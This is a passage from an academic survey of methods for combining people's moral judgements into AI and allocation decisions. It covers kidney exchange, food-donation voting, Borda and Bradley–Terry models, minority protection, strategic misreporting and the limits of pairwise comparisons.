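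Freedman and colleagues asked 100 people to name patient attributes that an allocation policy morally ought, and ought not, to take into account. Age was the most popular, with 80 responses for and 10 against, though the survey had mentioned it as an example. Behaviour that affects health came next (53 to 5), followed by general health (44 to 9). The researchers used these three attributes and gave each two values: 30 or 70 years old, one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. That makes eight types of patient and 28 possible pairs, and each of 289 new respondents judged all 28.

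The fitted Bradley–Terry scores run from 1 for the young, healthy patient who rarely drinks to 0.003 for the old patient who drinks heavily and has had cancer. The young patient who rarely drinks but has had cancer comes second, with 0.236. The algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the set of trades with the highest total score among those that reach this number.

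Noothigattu and colleagues' objection to reading choice probabilities as social values applies here too, since a score of 1 against 0.236 doesn't make the first patient four times as important. Freedman and colleagues accept this, and they tested how much it matters by replacing the scores with 1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on down to 0.993, which keeps the order of the eight types but makes the gaps tiny and equal. Over 20 simulations of five years each, patients were matched in nearly the same proportions under both sets of scores.

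The sizes of the scores can still matter in particular cases. Suppose the choice is between treating one patient of the top type and one of the bottom type, or two patients of the second type. The first plan has the higher total under the original scores, 1.003 to 0.472, but the second has the higher total under the evenly spaced ones, 1.998 to 1.993. The objection would be far more serious if the algorithm could give up transplants to treat higher-ranked patients, because under the original scores one patient of the top type outweighs four of the second. Freedman and colleagues rule this out because their respondents never compared groups of different sizes.

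This system produces a result close to a vote, although Noothigattu and colleagues are formally right that no voting takes place. When every pair appears equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks the options by how many comparisons they won. A respondent with a consistent ranking chooses each patient type once for every type ranked below it, which is its Borda score. The eight scores are therefore in essentially the same order as a Borda count over the 289 respondents would give, and the simulations suggest that the order is nearly all that matters.

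The tie-breaking had a large effect on which patients were matched. Both the standard and the adapted algorithm matched about 62 per cent of patients, but the adapted one matched the top-ranked patient type nearly twice as often as the bottom-ranked type. The change almost exclusively affected hard-to-match pairs, in which the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Freedman and colleagues present the system as a proof of concept and advise against using their weights in a real exchange.

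### Stakeholders' models vote on food donations

Less urgent decisions don't need a summary. In what Kahng and colleagues call virtual democracy, a system predicts each person's ranking of the current options and applies a voting rule to the predictions. The food-donation project used this method at 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes on surplus food from shops and other donors. Its dispatchers decided where each donation went, sometimes handling over 100 in a day. They often chose what was convenient, and a fifth of the recipient organisations received 70 per cent of the donations.

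Lee and colleagues recruited 23 participants from the charity's staff, recipient organisations, volunteer drivers and donors, and worked with them for a year. Fifteen completed all the individual sessions. Participants compared pairs of possible recipients described by features such as travel time, neighbourhood poverty rate and time since the last donation. They answered 40 to 50 questions at first, and 13 later answered another 50 to 100. The researchers fitted a Thurstone–Mosteller model to each participant's answers.

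Participants also wrote their own scoring rules, giving points to each feature, and then chose whether the written rule or the fitted model represented them better, without knowing which was which. Ten chose the fitted model and five the written rule. One volunteer realised while writing her rule that she had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided that size shouldn't count. A shelter manager chose his written rule although it predicted 76 per cent of his answers and the fitted model predicted 90 per cent. He thought policy should follow from principles rather than case-by-case choices.

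The researchers tested both kinds of model on 50 new comparisons from each of 14 participants:

| Model | Lowest accuracy | Average accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to comparisons | 56% | 83% | 94% |
| Written by the participant | 68% | 78% | 92% |

Noothigattu et al. and Kahng et al. both put the accuracy of the project's models at roughly 90 per cent. About half of the fitted models in this test were that accurate, but their average was not. For two volunteers, the written rule was at least 20 percentage points more accurate than the fitted model, so letting people choose between the two was a useful safeguard.

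For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the possible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. The votes aren't equal. All but one of the participants who gave a view thought that a group's influence should depend on its role, and the researchers averaged their suggestions:

| Group | Share of the vote |
|---|---|
| Charity staff | 46% |
| Recipient organisations | 24% |
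| Volunteers | 19% |
| Donors | 11% |

The study included three staff members, who each had about 15% of the votes. The people who eat the food had no votes, so Lee and colleagues relied on the recipient organisations to represent these people, partly because the charity had no contact details for the people themselves.

The system shows a dispatcher the top twelve recipients, each with its Borda score, its average rank within each group and the features on which it stands out, and the dispatcher makes the final decision. Participants came to trust the algorithm and see it as fair. Lee and colleagues report that, on past donations, it sent more food than the human dispatchers had to recipients with greater need, without making deliveries less efficient. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that voting was responsible, because the dispatchers had often chosen recipients for convenience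 and almost any algorithm that gave weight to need might have improved on them.

### Which voting rules withstand wrong predictions

A virtual democracy has to choose a voting rule for combining predicted votes, which are partly wrong. Kahng and colleagues therefore look for rules that are likely to give the same result on predicted rankings as on people's true rankings.

They describe the errors with the Mallows model, in which the probability of predicting a particular ranking is proportional to

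φ^(number of pairs on which it disagrees with the person's true ranking).

Predictions are accurate when φ is near 0 and random when φ = 1. A prediction correctly orders two options that are adjacent in the true ranking with probability 1 / (1 + φ), and the probability is higher for options further apart. This way of describing errors suits models that learn from pairwise comparisons, because their mistakes are also about pairs.

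In the earlier example, 55 people rank the options a, b, c and 45 rank them b, c, a. With φ = 0.25, a model orders neighbouring options correctly 80 per cent of the time and orders the top and bottom options correctly 91 per cent of the time.

| | True rankings | Predicted rankings, on average |
|---|---|---|
| People who rank a above b | 55 | 48 |
| Borda score of a | 110 | 107 |
| Borda score of b | 145 | 132 |
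| Borda score of c | 45 | 61 |

The majority for a over b has disappeared. People in the larger group rank a and b next to each other, so their models often swap the two. People in the smaller group rank them at opposite ends, so their models rarely do, and errors therefore take more votes from a than from b. Adding voters makes the averages more certain, so the wrong majority appears more consistently.

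Kahng and colleagues use a population of this shape to prove a result about every rule that follows the majority comparisons whenever these form a consistent order, including Copeland, Kemeny, ranked pairs and Schulze. For any level of noise, there are populations with large majorities in which such a rule will almost certainly put some pair of options in the wrong order. The Borda scores in the table move closer together but keep their order.

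Kahng and colleagues prove that the Borda count is reliable when the gap between two options is large enough. The chance that prediction errors reverse the two is then at most εⁿ, where n is the number of voters and ε is any small number chosen in advance. The required gap depends on ε, on the models' accuracy and on κ, the assumed distance in a person's ranking between the options used to test accuracy. They introduced κ to avoid overconfidence. A model that was 90 per cent accurate on neighbouring options would almost never be wrong about options 30 places apart, which seems implausible. The required gap grows only slightly faster than κ.

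In simulations with 100 voters and 40 options, the Borda count made no mistakes at φ = 0.3 or below when the true rankings clustered around one shared order. At φ = 0.4, where predictions put neighbouring options in the right order only 71 per cent of the time, it reversed even close pairs less than 1 per cent of the time. At higher noise levels it often reversed close pairs, but the error rate fell quickly as the gap between the two options widened.

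These results are a good argument for the Borda count in a food-donation service with hundreds of possible recipients, but they don't show that it gives the better answer. In the example, it reliably chooses b, although 55 of the 100 people prefer a to b. Someone who thinks the majority should win might want to improve the models and keep a majority rule.

For their guarantee, Kahng and colleagues also assume that each person's errors are independent of everyone else's, but models that share a feature list will share its omissions. They give every voter the same φ, whereas the accuracy of the fitted food-donation models ranged from 56 to 94 per cent. Unequal accuracy can reverse the result even when there are only two options. Suppose 55 of 100 people prefer a to b and their models predict this correctly 80 per cent of the time, while the other 45 prefer b and their models are correct 95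 per cent of the time. On average, a receives 44 votes from the first group and about 2 from the second, so it loses by 46 to 54. The Borda count, the Copeland rule and plurality are all equivalent to majority vote when there are two options, so switching between them would not help.

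## How combining judgements goes wrong

More accurate models would correct the prediction errors described at the end of the last section, but they would not prevent the failures below, which can happen even with unlimited data from every person.

### Consistent people count for more

In Noothigattu and colleagues' system, everybody contributes one weight vector to the average, but larger weights move the average further. Suppose two voters favour option x over option y by 0.8 each, and a third favours y by 2.0. With Thurstone–Mosteller noise, their models give these probabilities:

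| | Score of x minus score of y | Probability of choosing x |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 0.8 | 79% |
| Voter 2 | 0.8 | 79% |
| Voter 3 | −2.0 | 2% |
| Average | −0.13 | 53% |

The summary model picks y because the average score difference is negative. A vote would pick x by two to one. Averaging the three choice probabilities would also favour x, but only narrowly, since with logistic noise the average is almost exactly 50 per cent. Swap-dominance doesn't help, because it applies to the summary model after the averaging.

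The third voter may answer more consistently than the others without caring more. The model assumes the same amount of noise for everyone, so halving a person's noise doubles their fitted weights. Suppose each voter's true score difference is 1.6, but the first two answer with a noise of 2 and the third with a noise of 0.8. The fitted differences are then 1.6 / 2 = 0.8 for the first two and 1.6 / 0.8 = 2.0 for the third. Keswani and colleagues found that the people with the most stable answers about kidney patients used few features, so averaging may give extra influence to people with simple rules.

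Large weights can also reflect strong convictions, which some people would want to count. A person's choices can't distinguish strong convictions from low noise, because the choices depend only on the ratio of score differences to noise.

One remedy is to rescale every weight vector to length 1 before averaging, the length that Ge and colleagues assume in their work on surveys with one or two questions. The result then depends on the units of the features. For example, a person might have weights of 0.3 per year of life gained and 1.5 per dependent. This vector has length 1.53, so rescaling reduces the weight on dependents to 0.98. If the analyst measures life gained in decades, the first weight becomes 3, the length becomes 3.35, and the rescaled weight on dependents is only 0.45. The change of units more than halves the person's influence on how the system treats dependents.

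A better method is to rescale each person's weights so that everyone has the same typical score difference over the decisions the machine will face. Counting one vote per model for each decision also works, and needs no rescaling. Both methods remove the advantage that consistent people have, but they also discard information about who cares more.

### How much a minority wins

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, ask how a minority fares when a system averages weights. They give every weight vector length 1, which sets aside the problem of unequal influence. Their population consists of a majority and a minority, and everyone within a group has the same weights. In the machine's decisions, the difference between the two options is equally likely to point in any direction.

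Under these assumptions, only the angle between two weight vectors determines how often they disagree. Vectors at 0° never disagree, vectors at 180° always do, and in between the share of disputed cases is the angle divided by 180°. The average vector lies somewhere between the two groups' vectors, and the minority's share of the disputed cases is

(angle between the average and the majority) / (angle between the minority and the majority).

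Suppose the minority is 30 per cent of the population and the angle between its direction and the majority's is 90°. The average is 0.7 along the majority's direction and 0.3 along the minority's. It therefore lies arctan(0.3 / 0.7), or about 23°, from the majority's direction, so the minority wins 23 / 90, or 26 per cent, of the disputes.

| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Disputes a 30% minority wins | Decisions against the minority, per 100 cases |
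|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 30% | 12 |
| 90° | 50% | 26% | 37 |
| 120° | 67% | 21% | 53 |
| 150° | 83% | 13% | 73 |
| 180° | 100% | 0% | 100 |

The minority's share falls as disagreement becomes more common. When the angle between the two vectors exceeds 90°, part of the minority's vector points directly against the majority's. That part shortens the average without turning it, and only the direction of the average affects decisions.

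Averaging gives the minority less than 30 per cent of the disputes, but a majority vote on each case would give it none. The minority wins the disputes in which its score difference is more than 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3, times the majority's. At 90°, these are mostly cases that matter a lot to the minority. If we weight each dispute by the minority's score difference, it wins 39 per cent of the total, which is more than its share of the population. At 150° it wins only 11 per cent. So averaging protects a minority with different concerns fairly well, provided that scores are comparable between people, but gives little to one with nearly opposite values.

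The analysis is theoretical, and Feffer and colleagues did not measure the angles between real groups. They chose uniform groups to show the mechanism clearly, and they expect the problem to persist when members of a group differ. The numbers would change, because a group whose members' vectors point in different directions has a shorter average vector, and so less influence, than a uniform group of the same size.

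The assumption about cases matters more. Suppose the groups hold equally strong, opposite views on whether a car should protect its passengers or pedestrians, and agree on everything else. The angle between their vectors might be small, and according to the table the minority would then win nearly its full share of the disputes. But if the two options in every disputed dilemma differ only in who is inside the car, the minority loses all of them.

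A minority may also have lost influence before the averaging begins, because partial pooling moves the estimates for unusual people towards the group mean.

### Reporting false values

So far, both groups have reported their weights honestly. If people know how the system combines the reports, they can do better by lying.

Suppose 70 per cent of people care only about saving the young, and 30 per cent care only about saving those who obey the law. If everyone is honest, the average weights are 0.7 for youth and 0.3 for obedience. The majority could instead report weights of 0.90 for youth and −0.43 for obedience, as if they wanted to save jaywalkers. The averages would then be 0.7 × 0.90 = 0.63 for youth and 0.7 × (−0.43) + 0.3 × 1 ≈ 0 for obedience, so the car would give no weight to obedience, as the majority wants.

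Feffer and colleagues prove that a majority can always do this, whatever the minority reports. The minority has much less power. With α as its share of the population, it can turn the average away from the majority's reported vector by at most

arcsin(α / (1 − α)),

which is about 25° for a minority of 30 per cent. If the majority stays honest and the groups are 150° apart, the best lie raises the minority's share of disputes from 13 to 17 per cent. To tell that lie, the minority has to understate its disagreement, by reporting a vector 115° from the majority's instead of 150°.

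When both groups can lie, the majority wins every dispute in any pure-strategy equilibrium, which is a pair of reports where neither group can do better by changing only its own. If the majority were losing any dispute, it could switch to a report that wins all of them. The majority's false report about jaywalkers and the minority's honest report form one such equilibrium.

An equilibrium exists only if the angle between the groups' true values is less than 180° − arcsin(α / (1 − α)), where α is the minority's share. The limit is about 155° for a minority of 30 per cent and 125° for one of 45 per cent. Beyond this limit, at least one group always has a reason to change its report, and the model doesn't predict where the average will settle.

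Lying to move the average is a real danger for a small panel, but probably not for the Moral Machine. Its users answered dilemmas instead of stating weights, and they couldn't see the average. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members of a group need not coordinate, as long as they know the group sizes and the direction of the average. But one report among 1.3 million has almost no effect, so an individual has little reason to work out a lie that would help them. In the food-donation project, by contrast, each of three staff members had about 15 per cent of the vote.

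Switching to a Borda count doesn't remove the incentive to misreport preferences. In the last section's example, 55 people rank three options a, b, c and 45 rank them b, c, a, and b wins with 145 points to a's 110. If the 55 pretend that b is their last choice, a wins with 110 points to c's 100 and b's 90.

### Medians and lotteries

A median is harder to manipulate than an average. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each weight separately, so exaggerating a weight that is already above the middle doesn't change the result. The median also limits the effect of runaway fits. In the earlier example, where one weight of 5 outweighed nine of −0.3 in the average, the median is −0.3.

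For minorities, however, the median is worse than averaging honestly reported weights. When more than half of the population has the same weights, the median equals those weights, so the majority wins every dispute without having to lie. Feffer and colleagues also consider the geometric median, the vector with the smallest total distance to everyone's vectors. It is not strategy-proof in general, so a person can sometimes gain by misreporting.

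In theory, random dictatorship solves both problems. The system draws one person at random and follows that person's weights. Nobody gains by lying, since a person's report matters only when the system follows it. If the system makes a new draw for each decision, a 30 per cent minority wins 30 per cent of disputes on average, whatever the angle between the groups' weights.

Economists have called the method unattractive because it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person drawn. It also can't produce a compromise. If half the population ranks three options a, b, c and the other half ranks them c, b, a, the system never chooses b, even if everyone likes b nearly as much as their favourite. If a few people would save a dog before a child, the system will occasionally do the same. Feffer and colleagues conclude that no mechanism will reconcile conflicting values by itself,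 and that people also need ways to debate them.

### Disagreement that looks like noise

The systems above at least start with a separate model of each person or group. Many others, including Freedman and colleagues' kidney exchange, fit one model to everyone's answers, so they have to treat disagreement as noise.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, show how this affects the fitted scores. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but isn't available to the model, such as who is answering, what mood they are in, and which instructions they received. They prove that a Bradley–Terry fit still ranks options by their Borda count, as it did in the kidney study, provided that the survey compares every pair equally often and each option's score can take any value. An option's Borda count here is the average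 probability that people choose it over another option.

Hidden context is harmless when it acts like ordinary noise. If it varies independently from option to option, with the same distribution for each, the fitted ranking generally matches the ranking by average score. The two rankings can differ when some options divide people much more than others.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Its developers ask users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose, using invented values, that the information is worth 10 to each of the 20 per cent of users who have low incomes and −1 to each of the other 80 per cent, who find it a nuisance. On average, giving the information is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But 80 per cent of the answers are no, so the fitted model scores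 giving the information below leaving it out.

The problem goes beyond the majority being wrong about the total benefit, as the example of the 100 people with three options shows. Suppose each person's favourite is worth 1 to them, their middle option 0.1 and their last choice 0.

| Option | Average value | Average share choosing it over another option |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.55 | 55% |
| b | 0.505 | 72.5% |
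| c | 0.045 | 22.5% |

Option a has the highest average value, and 55 of the 100 people prefer it to each of the others, but the fitted model puts b first. If the survey had compared only a and b, the model would have put a first, so including a third option that hardly anyone wants reverses the decision.

More data can't solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there is hidden context, no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone. In the Pell Grant example, the choices would be the same if low-income students valued the information at 1 instead of 10. Ge and colleagues can recover average weights from single answers only because they assume everyone's weight vector has the same length.

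As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues estimate a distribution of scores for each option instead of one number. In the simpler of their two versions, each option has a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and

P(a over b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²)).

A large s suggests that something the model can't observe affects how people judge the option. A cautious system can then avoid options that might score very badly with some people or by some standard.

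The researchers tested this on comparisons of chatbot replies. Raters had judged which reply was more helpful for half of the data and which was less harmful for the other half, but the models were not given the instruction that applied to each comparison. The researchers then scored pairs of replies to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. Each pair had one safe reply and one harmful one.

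| Model | Prefers the harmful reply | Accuracy in judging helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fit, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary fit, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary fit, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Score distributions, both, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Score distributions, both, ranked cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows use the second version, which gives a probability to each of several possible scores. Ranking cautiously means using the score that has only about 1 per cent of the estimated distribution below it. This cut the rate of harmful choices by more than half without affecting helpfulness, so the method detected a conflict that nobody had labelled.

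The conflict in this test was unusually clear because raters worked from two different instructions. With only one answer from each person, the method can fail to detect moral disagreement, because the same answers could come from two opposite camps or from a population with evenly spread values. A survey that collects several answers from each person can use separate or hierarchical models instead.

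### Rejecting what everyone prefers

The connection with the Borda count holds only if each option can have any score. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that when scores are weighted sums of features, a pooled fit can rank option A below option B even though everyone prefers A. This violates what economists call Pareto optimality, which the Borda count always satisfies.

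Their proof uses three very different options and a near copy of each, for six in total. The table below applies the same design to kidney patients.

| Patient | Age | Time on the waiting list |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 years | 5 years |
| A′ | 30 years 1 month | 5 years |
| B | 50 years | 5 years |
| B′ | 50 years 1 month | 5 years |
| C | 70 years | 1 year |
| C′ | 70 years 1 month | 1 year 1 month |

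Sixty people favour patients who are younger or have waited longer, and count a year of waiting as much as two years of age. They rank the patients in the order A, A′, B, B′, C′, C. The other forty favour older patients and ignore waiting time, so their order is C′, C, B′, B, A′, A. Everyone puts C′ above C, the majority because C′ has waited longer and the minority because C′ is older.

If we fit one Bradley–Terry model with two weights to all their comparisons, the best fit gives about 0.013 for each year younger and 0.006 for each year of waiting. The extra month of age then lowers the score of C′ more than the extra month of waiting raises it, so C scores higher. The difference is tiny, but a system that follows the scores would give the kidney to C.

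The large differences between patients determine the weights. People choose A over B 60 per cent of the time, and B over C just as often, so the fit makes the two gaps in score nearly equal. A and B differ by 20 years of age, while B and C differ by 20 years of age and four years of waiting, so the fit must give waiting almost no weight. Everyone chooses C′ over C, which is evidence against this, but those two patients differ so little that the comparison hardly changes the weights.

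Ge and colleagues prove the result for a large class of fitting methods, including the Bradley–Terry model, that penalise each disagreement with a voter according to how far apart the two scores are. These methods can also fail to produce a complete ranking that a majority agrees on, even when some set of weights can reproduce it. In the example, 60 people agree on such a ranking, and the fit produces a different one.

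The problem doesn't require unanimity, which is rare among thousands of respondents, if only because some misclick. A preference shared by 99 per cent would move the weights even less than a unanimous one.

Averaging separate models avoids this mistake. If C′ scores higher than C under every person's weights, it also scores higher under the average of those weights. This is a good argument for Noothigattu and colleagues' separate models over a single pooled one if the individual models are accurate, but with 14 answers per person they often won't be.

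Ge and colleagues first tried fitting the model only to the majority's choice in each pair. This meets the condition about majorities but can still reject an option that everyone prefers, as can any rule for weighted sums that uses only the direction of each majority. Their solution allows only rankings that some set of weights can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. From the options that can come first in such a ranking, it picks the one that wins the most majority comparisons, then fills each later position in the same way. For the six patients, this gives the 60 people's ranking, with C′ above C.

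This rule satisfies both conditions and a computer can apply it quickly, but Ge and colleagues did not test it on real judgements. It also does not protect minorities. In the example, the 40 people get their way only where the other 60 agree with them.

Later work has looked for conditions under which ordinary fitting is safe, and one possible condition concerns the choice of questions. If the comparisons point evenly in all directions, the symmetry that makes single answers informative also makes a pooled logistic fit point along the average of everyone's length-1 weight vectors. The fit then can't rank an option that everyone prefers below the alternative. The six patients break this condition badly, as do most real surveys. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) continue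 this work. Ge and colleagues also cite a discouraging 2025 result that, with a fixed set of comparisons, no rule can guarantee an option whose average score is within a constant factor of the best one's.

### Penalising unequal outcomes

A survey with at least two answers per person can reveal how widely opinions are spread, and a decision rule can use that information. In the same work on short surveys, Ge and colleagues suggest choosing the option with the highest

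average score − λ × standard deviation of the scores,

where λ sets how much inequality counts. Suppose option x is worth 0.2 to everyone, while y is worth 1 to 60 per cent of people and −0.8 to the rest. Option y has the higher average, 0.28, but its standard deviation is 0.88. With λ = 0.5, y gets 0.28 − 0.44 = −0.16 and x wins.

The penalty is meant to protect people from unequal outcomes, but it also applies when some people gain more than others and nobody loses. Suppose one option is worth 1 to everyone and another is worth 1.1 to half the population and 3.1 to the other half. Everyone is better off with the second option, but its average is 2.1 and its standard deviation is 1, so with λ = 1.2 it scores only 0.9 and the rule chooses the first.

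Another of their measures is used to choose a small set of options, and it counts only each person's favourite in the set. It suits systems that can offer several options at once, such as chatbots, but not self-driving cars, which can carry out only one action.

### Taking turns over many decisions

A system that makes many decisions can treat a minority fairly without making each decision a compromise. In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, Chandak, Goel and Peters study rules under which a group that makes up 30 per cent of voters and always agrees gets its way in about 30 per cent of decisions.

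Under one such rule, Sequential Phragmén, the voters who approve of the chosen option split one unit of "load" for each decision. The rule picks the option that keeps the largest individual total as low as possible. Suppose seven voters always want one thing and three always want another. The first decision would add 1/7 to each majority voter's total or 1/3 to each minority voter's, so the majority wins. It also wins the second, which brings its members' totals to 2/7. A third win would bring them to 3/7, which is more than the 1/3 each minority voter would carry after a first win, so the minority wins that decision. After ten decisions, the majority has won seven and the minority three.

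This rule doesn't require information about future decisions, so a car or a food charity could use it. The paper's other two rules give stronger guarantees in some respects but need more information. The Method of Equal Shares requires the number of decisions in advance, and Proportional Approval Voting requires all the options and votes.

Chandak and colleagues tested the rules on the Moral Machine data, using models of 197 countries as voters. In each of 100 rounds, every country's model approved its top-ranked outcome out of 100. They compared the rules with ordinary approval voting, which picks the outcome with the most approvals, and with a single model trained on 100 answers from each country.

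The single model made the same decision as approval voting in 84 per cent of rounds, so training on a balanced sample did not give smaller groups a proportional say. The proportional rules distributed approved decisions much more equally between countries, as measured by the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. A country at the 25th percentile, which has a lower share of approved decisions than three quarters of the others, also fared better under these rules than under approval voting or the single model. Chandak and colleagues show the size of these gains only in a chart.

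Approval voting always achieves the highest possible average share of approved decisions, so a rule that distributes satisfaction more equally may lower that average, though the loss can be small. When the researchers applied the rules to votes from American elections in 2022, Proportional Approval Voting distributed satisfaction more equally than ordinary approval voting, and its average was almost as high.

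The Moral Machine test probably overstates how much proportional rules would change. The researchers drew the outcomes from the 500, out of 240,000, on which countries disagreed most, because the countries' models largely agreed about randomly chosen ones. Each country also had one vote, whatever its population, so a minority within a country may still have no influence.

Voters can also manipulate proportional rules. Supporters of a winning option give up some influence over later decisions, so a voter who expects an option to win anyway can gain by pretending not to approve of it. Chandak and colleagues note that no proportional rule in their setting can rule out lies that benefit the voter.

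Taking turns can work well for a food charity, which can send one delivery to a nearby shelter and the next to a poorer one further away, so that both groups of stakeholders get something they want. With self-driving cars and kidney allocation, two identical cases could have opposite outcomes because of who won the previous disputes. A patient who is denied a kidney for that reason has a strong complaint, even if the rule has treated every group of voters fairly. The rules also count all decisions equally, so a minority could get its full share of wins from minor cases and lose the ones it cares about most. Chandak and colleagues suggest weighting decisions by importance, but that requires knowing how strongly people feel, which pairwise comparisons don't directly measure.

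## What pairwise choices leave out

Someone may want a hospital to alternate between prioritizing younger and older patients, so that neither group always loses. A pairwise comparison can't record this preference because it covers only one case at a time.

### Values about a whole policy

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, call such a value inseparable because the choice it supports in one case depends on what happens in the others. In their simplest example, a system hands out two equally useful goods, one at a time, and each can go to either the respondent's relative or a stranger, so there are four possible rules. Suppose the respondent gives a weight of 0.9 to equality and 0.1 to family. A rule scores 1 for equality if each person gets one good and 0 otherwise. Its family score is the share of the goods that goes to the relative.

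| First good, second good | Equality | Family | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative, relative | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Relative, stranger | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Stranger, relative | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Stranger, stranger | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The respondent wants the relative and the stranger to get one good each, but the survey covers each good in a separate question. Equality favours giving the first good to whoever won't get the second. The respondent isn't told who that is, so the egalitarian reasons for choosing either person are equally strong and cancel out. The same happens with the second good, so a small preference for family leads the respondent to choose the relative both times. Software that fits a random utility model to these answers then treats the respondent as caring only about family, and gives both goods to the relative. That rule is worth 0.10 to the respondent, while an equal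 split is worth 0.95.

Asking more questions of this kind doesn't help. Flanigan and Si prove that when a value supplies equal and opposite reasons in every comparison, removing it changes only how noisy the answers appear. A respondent with a weight of 0.1 on family gives the same answers as one with a weight of 0.5 and five times as much noise. Even a researcher who suspects that the respondent is an egalitarian can't estimate how strongly.

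When the reasons don't cancel exactly, the result can be just as bad. Suppose a respondent thinks that 60 per cent of kidneys should go to patient group A and 40 per cent to group B. The value of a rule is −2 × (A's share − 0.6)², and there are two kidneys. One kidney each is worth −0.02, both to A is worth −0.32, and both to B is worth −0.72. If the other kidney goes to B, giving this one to A is better by 0.70. If the other goes to A, giving this one to A is worse by 0.30. A respondent who averages these two cases favours A in both questions, so the software gives both kidneys to A. Here the answers do contain some evidence of the real goal, but the software could interpret it correctly only if it were already programmed to assume a proportional split.

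The principle of treating like cases alike also can't be reduced to separate pairwise judgements. A respondent may insist that two patients who differ only in ethnicity should have the same priority relative to a third. Asking whether the first patient should get a kidney before the third doesn't reveal this view, since the respondent could accept either answer as long as it also applied to the second patient.

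These results assume that respondents consider every possible background policy and favour none. Real people might instead remember their last answer and alternate, which would make an egalitarian look indifferent rather than devoted to family. The examples also have only two decisions, and Flanigan and Si didn't measure how much such values affect real answers. The research they cite shows that people care about fair distribution and fair procedures, which is a good reason to take the problem seriously but doesn't show how large it is.

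As a remedy, they suggest asking people to describe in words how a policy should behave, turning each description into a formula, and using comparisons only to estimate each formula's weight. The translation could easily go wrong. Where the reasons cancel exactly, as in the example with the relative, this method would still not be enough, and the researcher would have to ask about whole policies.

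### Priorities that depend on earlier decisions

Researchers can ask about more than a single case by telling respondents what has already happened. Chen, Williams and colleagues (2023) did this for the allocation of medicine in *Local Justice and Machine Learning*. They cite Memorial Medical Center in New Orleans, where staff could not evacuate every patient from the storm-damaged building. Over several days, the staff moved from putting the most vulnerable patients first to trying to achieve the greatest overall benefit.

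Chen and colleagues asked respondents to imagine an epidemic with one effective cure and too few doses. Officials distribute the doses in phases, giving each phase's doses to one of six overlapping groups: the elderly, the medically vulnerable, caregivers, people who had followed public-health advice, military personnel and essential workers. Each question described the current state of the epidemic and compared two plans for the next three phases, showing how many people in each group would be cured, die or remain at risk under each plan.

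The researchers model the value of a situation as

Σᵢ wᵢ × min(xᵢ, cᵢ),

where xᵢ is the share of group i that has received the cure, wᵢ is the respondent's weight for the group, and cᵢ is the share at which the respondent thinks the group has had enough. Suppose caregivers have a weight of 3 and a limit of 40 per cent, while the elderly have a weight of 2 and a limit of 80 per cent. Curing another 1 per cent of caregivers then counts for more than curing another 1 per cent of the elderly until 40 per cent of caregivers are cured. After that, further doses for caregivers count for nothing and the elderly come first. A weighted sum without limits could never produce this switch.

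In the experiment, 33 crowd workers each answered 20 questions and wrote a short reason for every choice. When few people had been cured, caregivers were the most common top priority. As more people were cured, more respondents put essential workers, the elderly or those who had followed public-health advice first. Chen and colleagues say the sample is too small to establish statistical significance. They also note that the average value of curing a group levelled off as more of its members were cured, as one would expect if each extra dose brings less benefit. But with positive weights, their formula always produces this shape, whatever people answer. The written reasons are better evidence, and they generally agreed with the fitted preferences. One respondent put essential workers ahead of the elderly because the elderly had less time left to contribute to society.

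Including the history in the question would also help the egalitarian in the earlier example, who could answer easily once told who was getting the other good. But it makes the question much harder, because respondents have to compare two three-phase plans for six groups. This loses much of the simplicity that made pairwise comparisons attractive.

### When people cannot decide

People also struggle with single cases. One of the 20 people Keswani and colleagues interviewed about kidney allocation had to choose between giving 10 more years of life to a patient with one dependent and giving 20 to a patient with no dependents. The interviewee said that 10 more years could let a parent see a child reach adulthood, and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

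Flanigan and Si searched the transcripts, by hand and with a language model, for five signs of indecision: saying that the choice was hard, going back and forth, hedging, self-correction, and discomfort at having to choose. They found at least one sign in 18 of the 20 interviews. Eight people showed signs on two or more of their three comparisons. These figures probably overstate how often people are undecided in an ordinary survey, because Keswani and colleagues had deliberately included hard comparisons, and because phrases such as "I guess" counted as hedging, though some people use them habitually.

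A random utility model can't distinguish a person who is torn from one who hardly cares, because it uses only the difference between two scores. Flanigan and Si instead add up the reasons for each option separately. Suppose a respondent's weights are 0.5 for years of life gained, 0.4 for dependents and 0.1 for drinking, and each feature runs from 0 to 1. All the patients in the next table drink equally little. The last column gives the probability of choosing X in a forced choice, with logistic noise at the level Flanigan and Si use.

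| Patient X compared with Y | Reasons for X | Reasons for Y | State | Forced choice of X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far more years, far fewer dependents | 0.40 | 0.36 | Conflict | 60% |
| Slightly more years, slightly fewer dependents | 0.05 | 0.01 | Indifference | 60% |
| Far more years, slightly fewer dependents | 0.40 | 0.04 | Decided | 97% |

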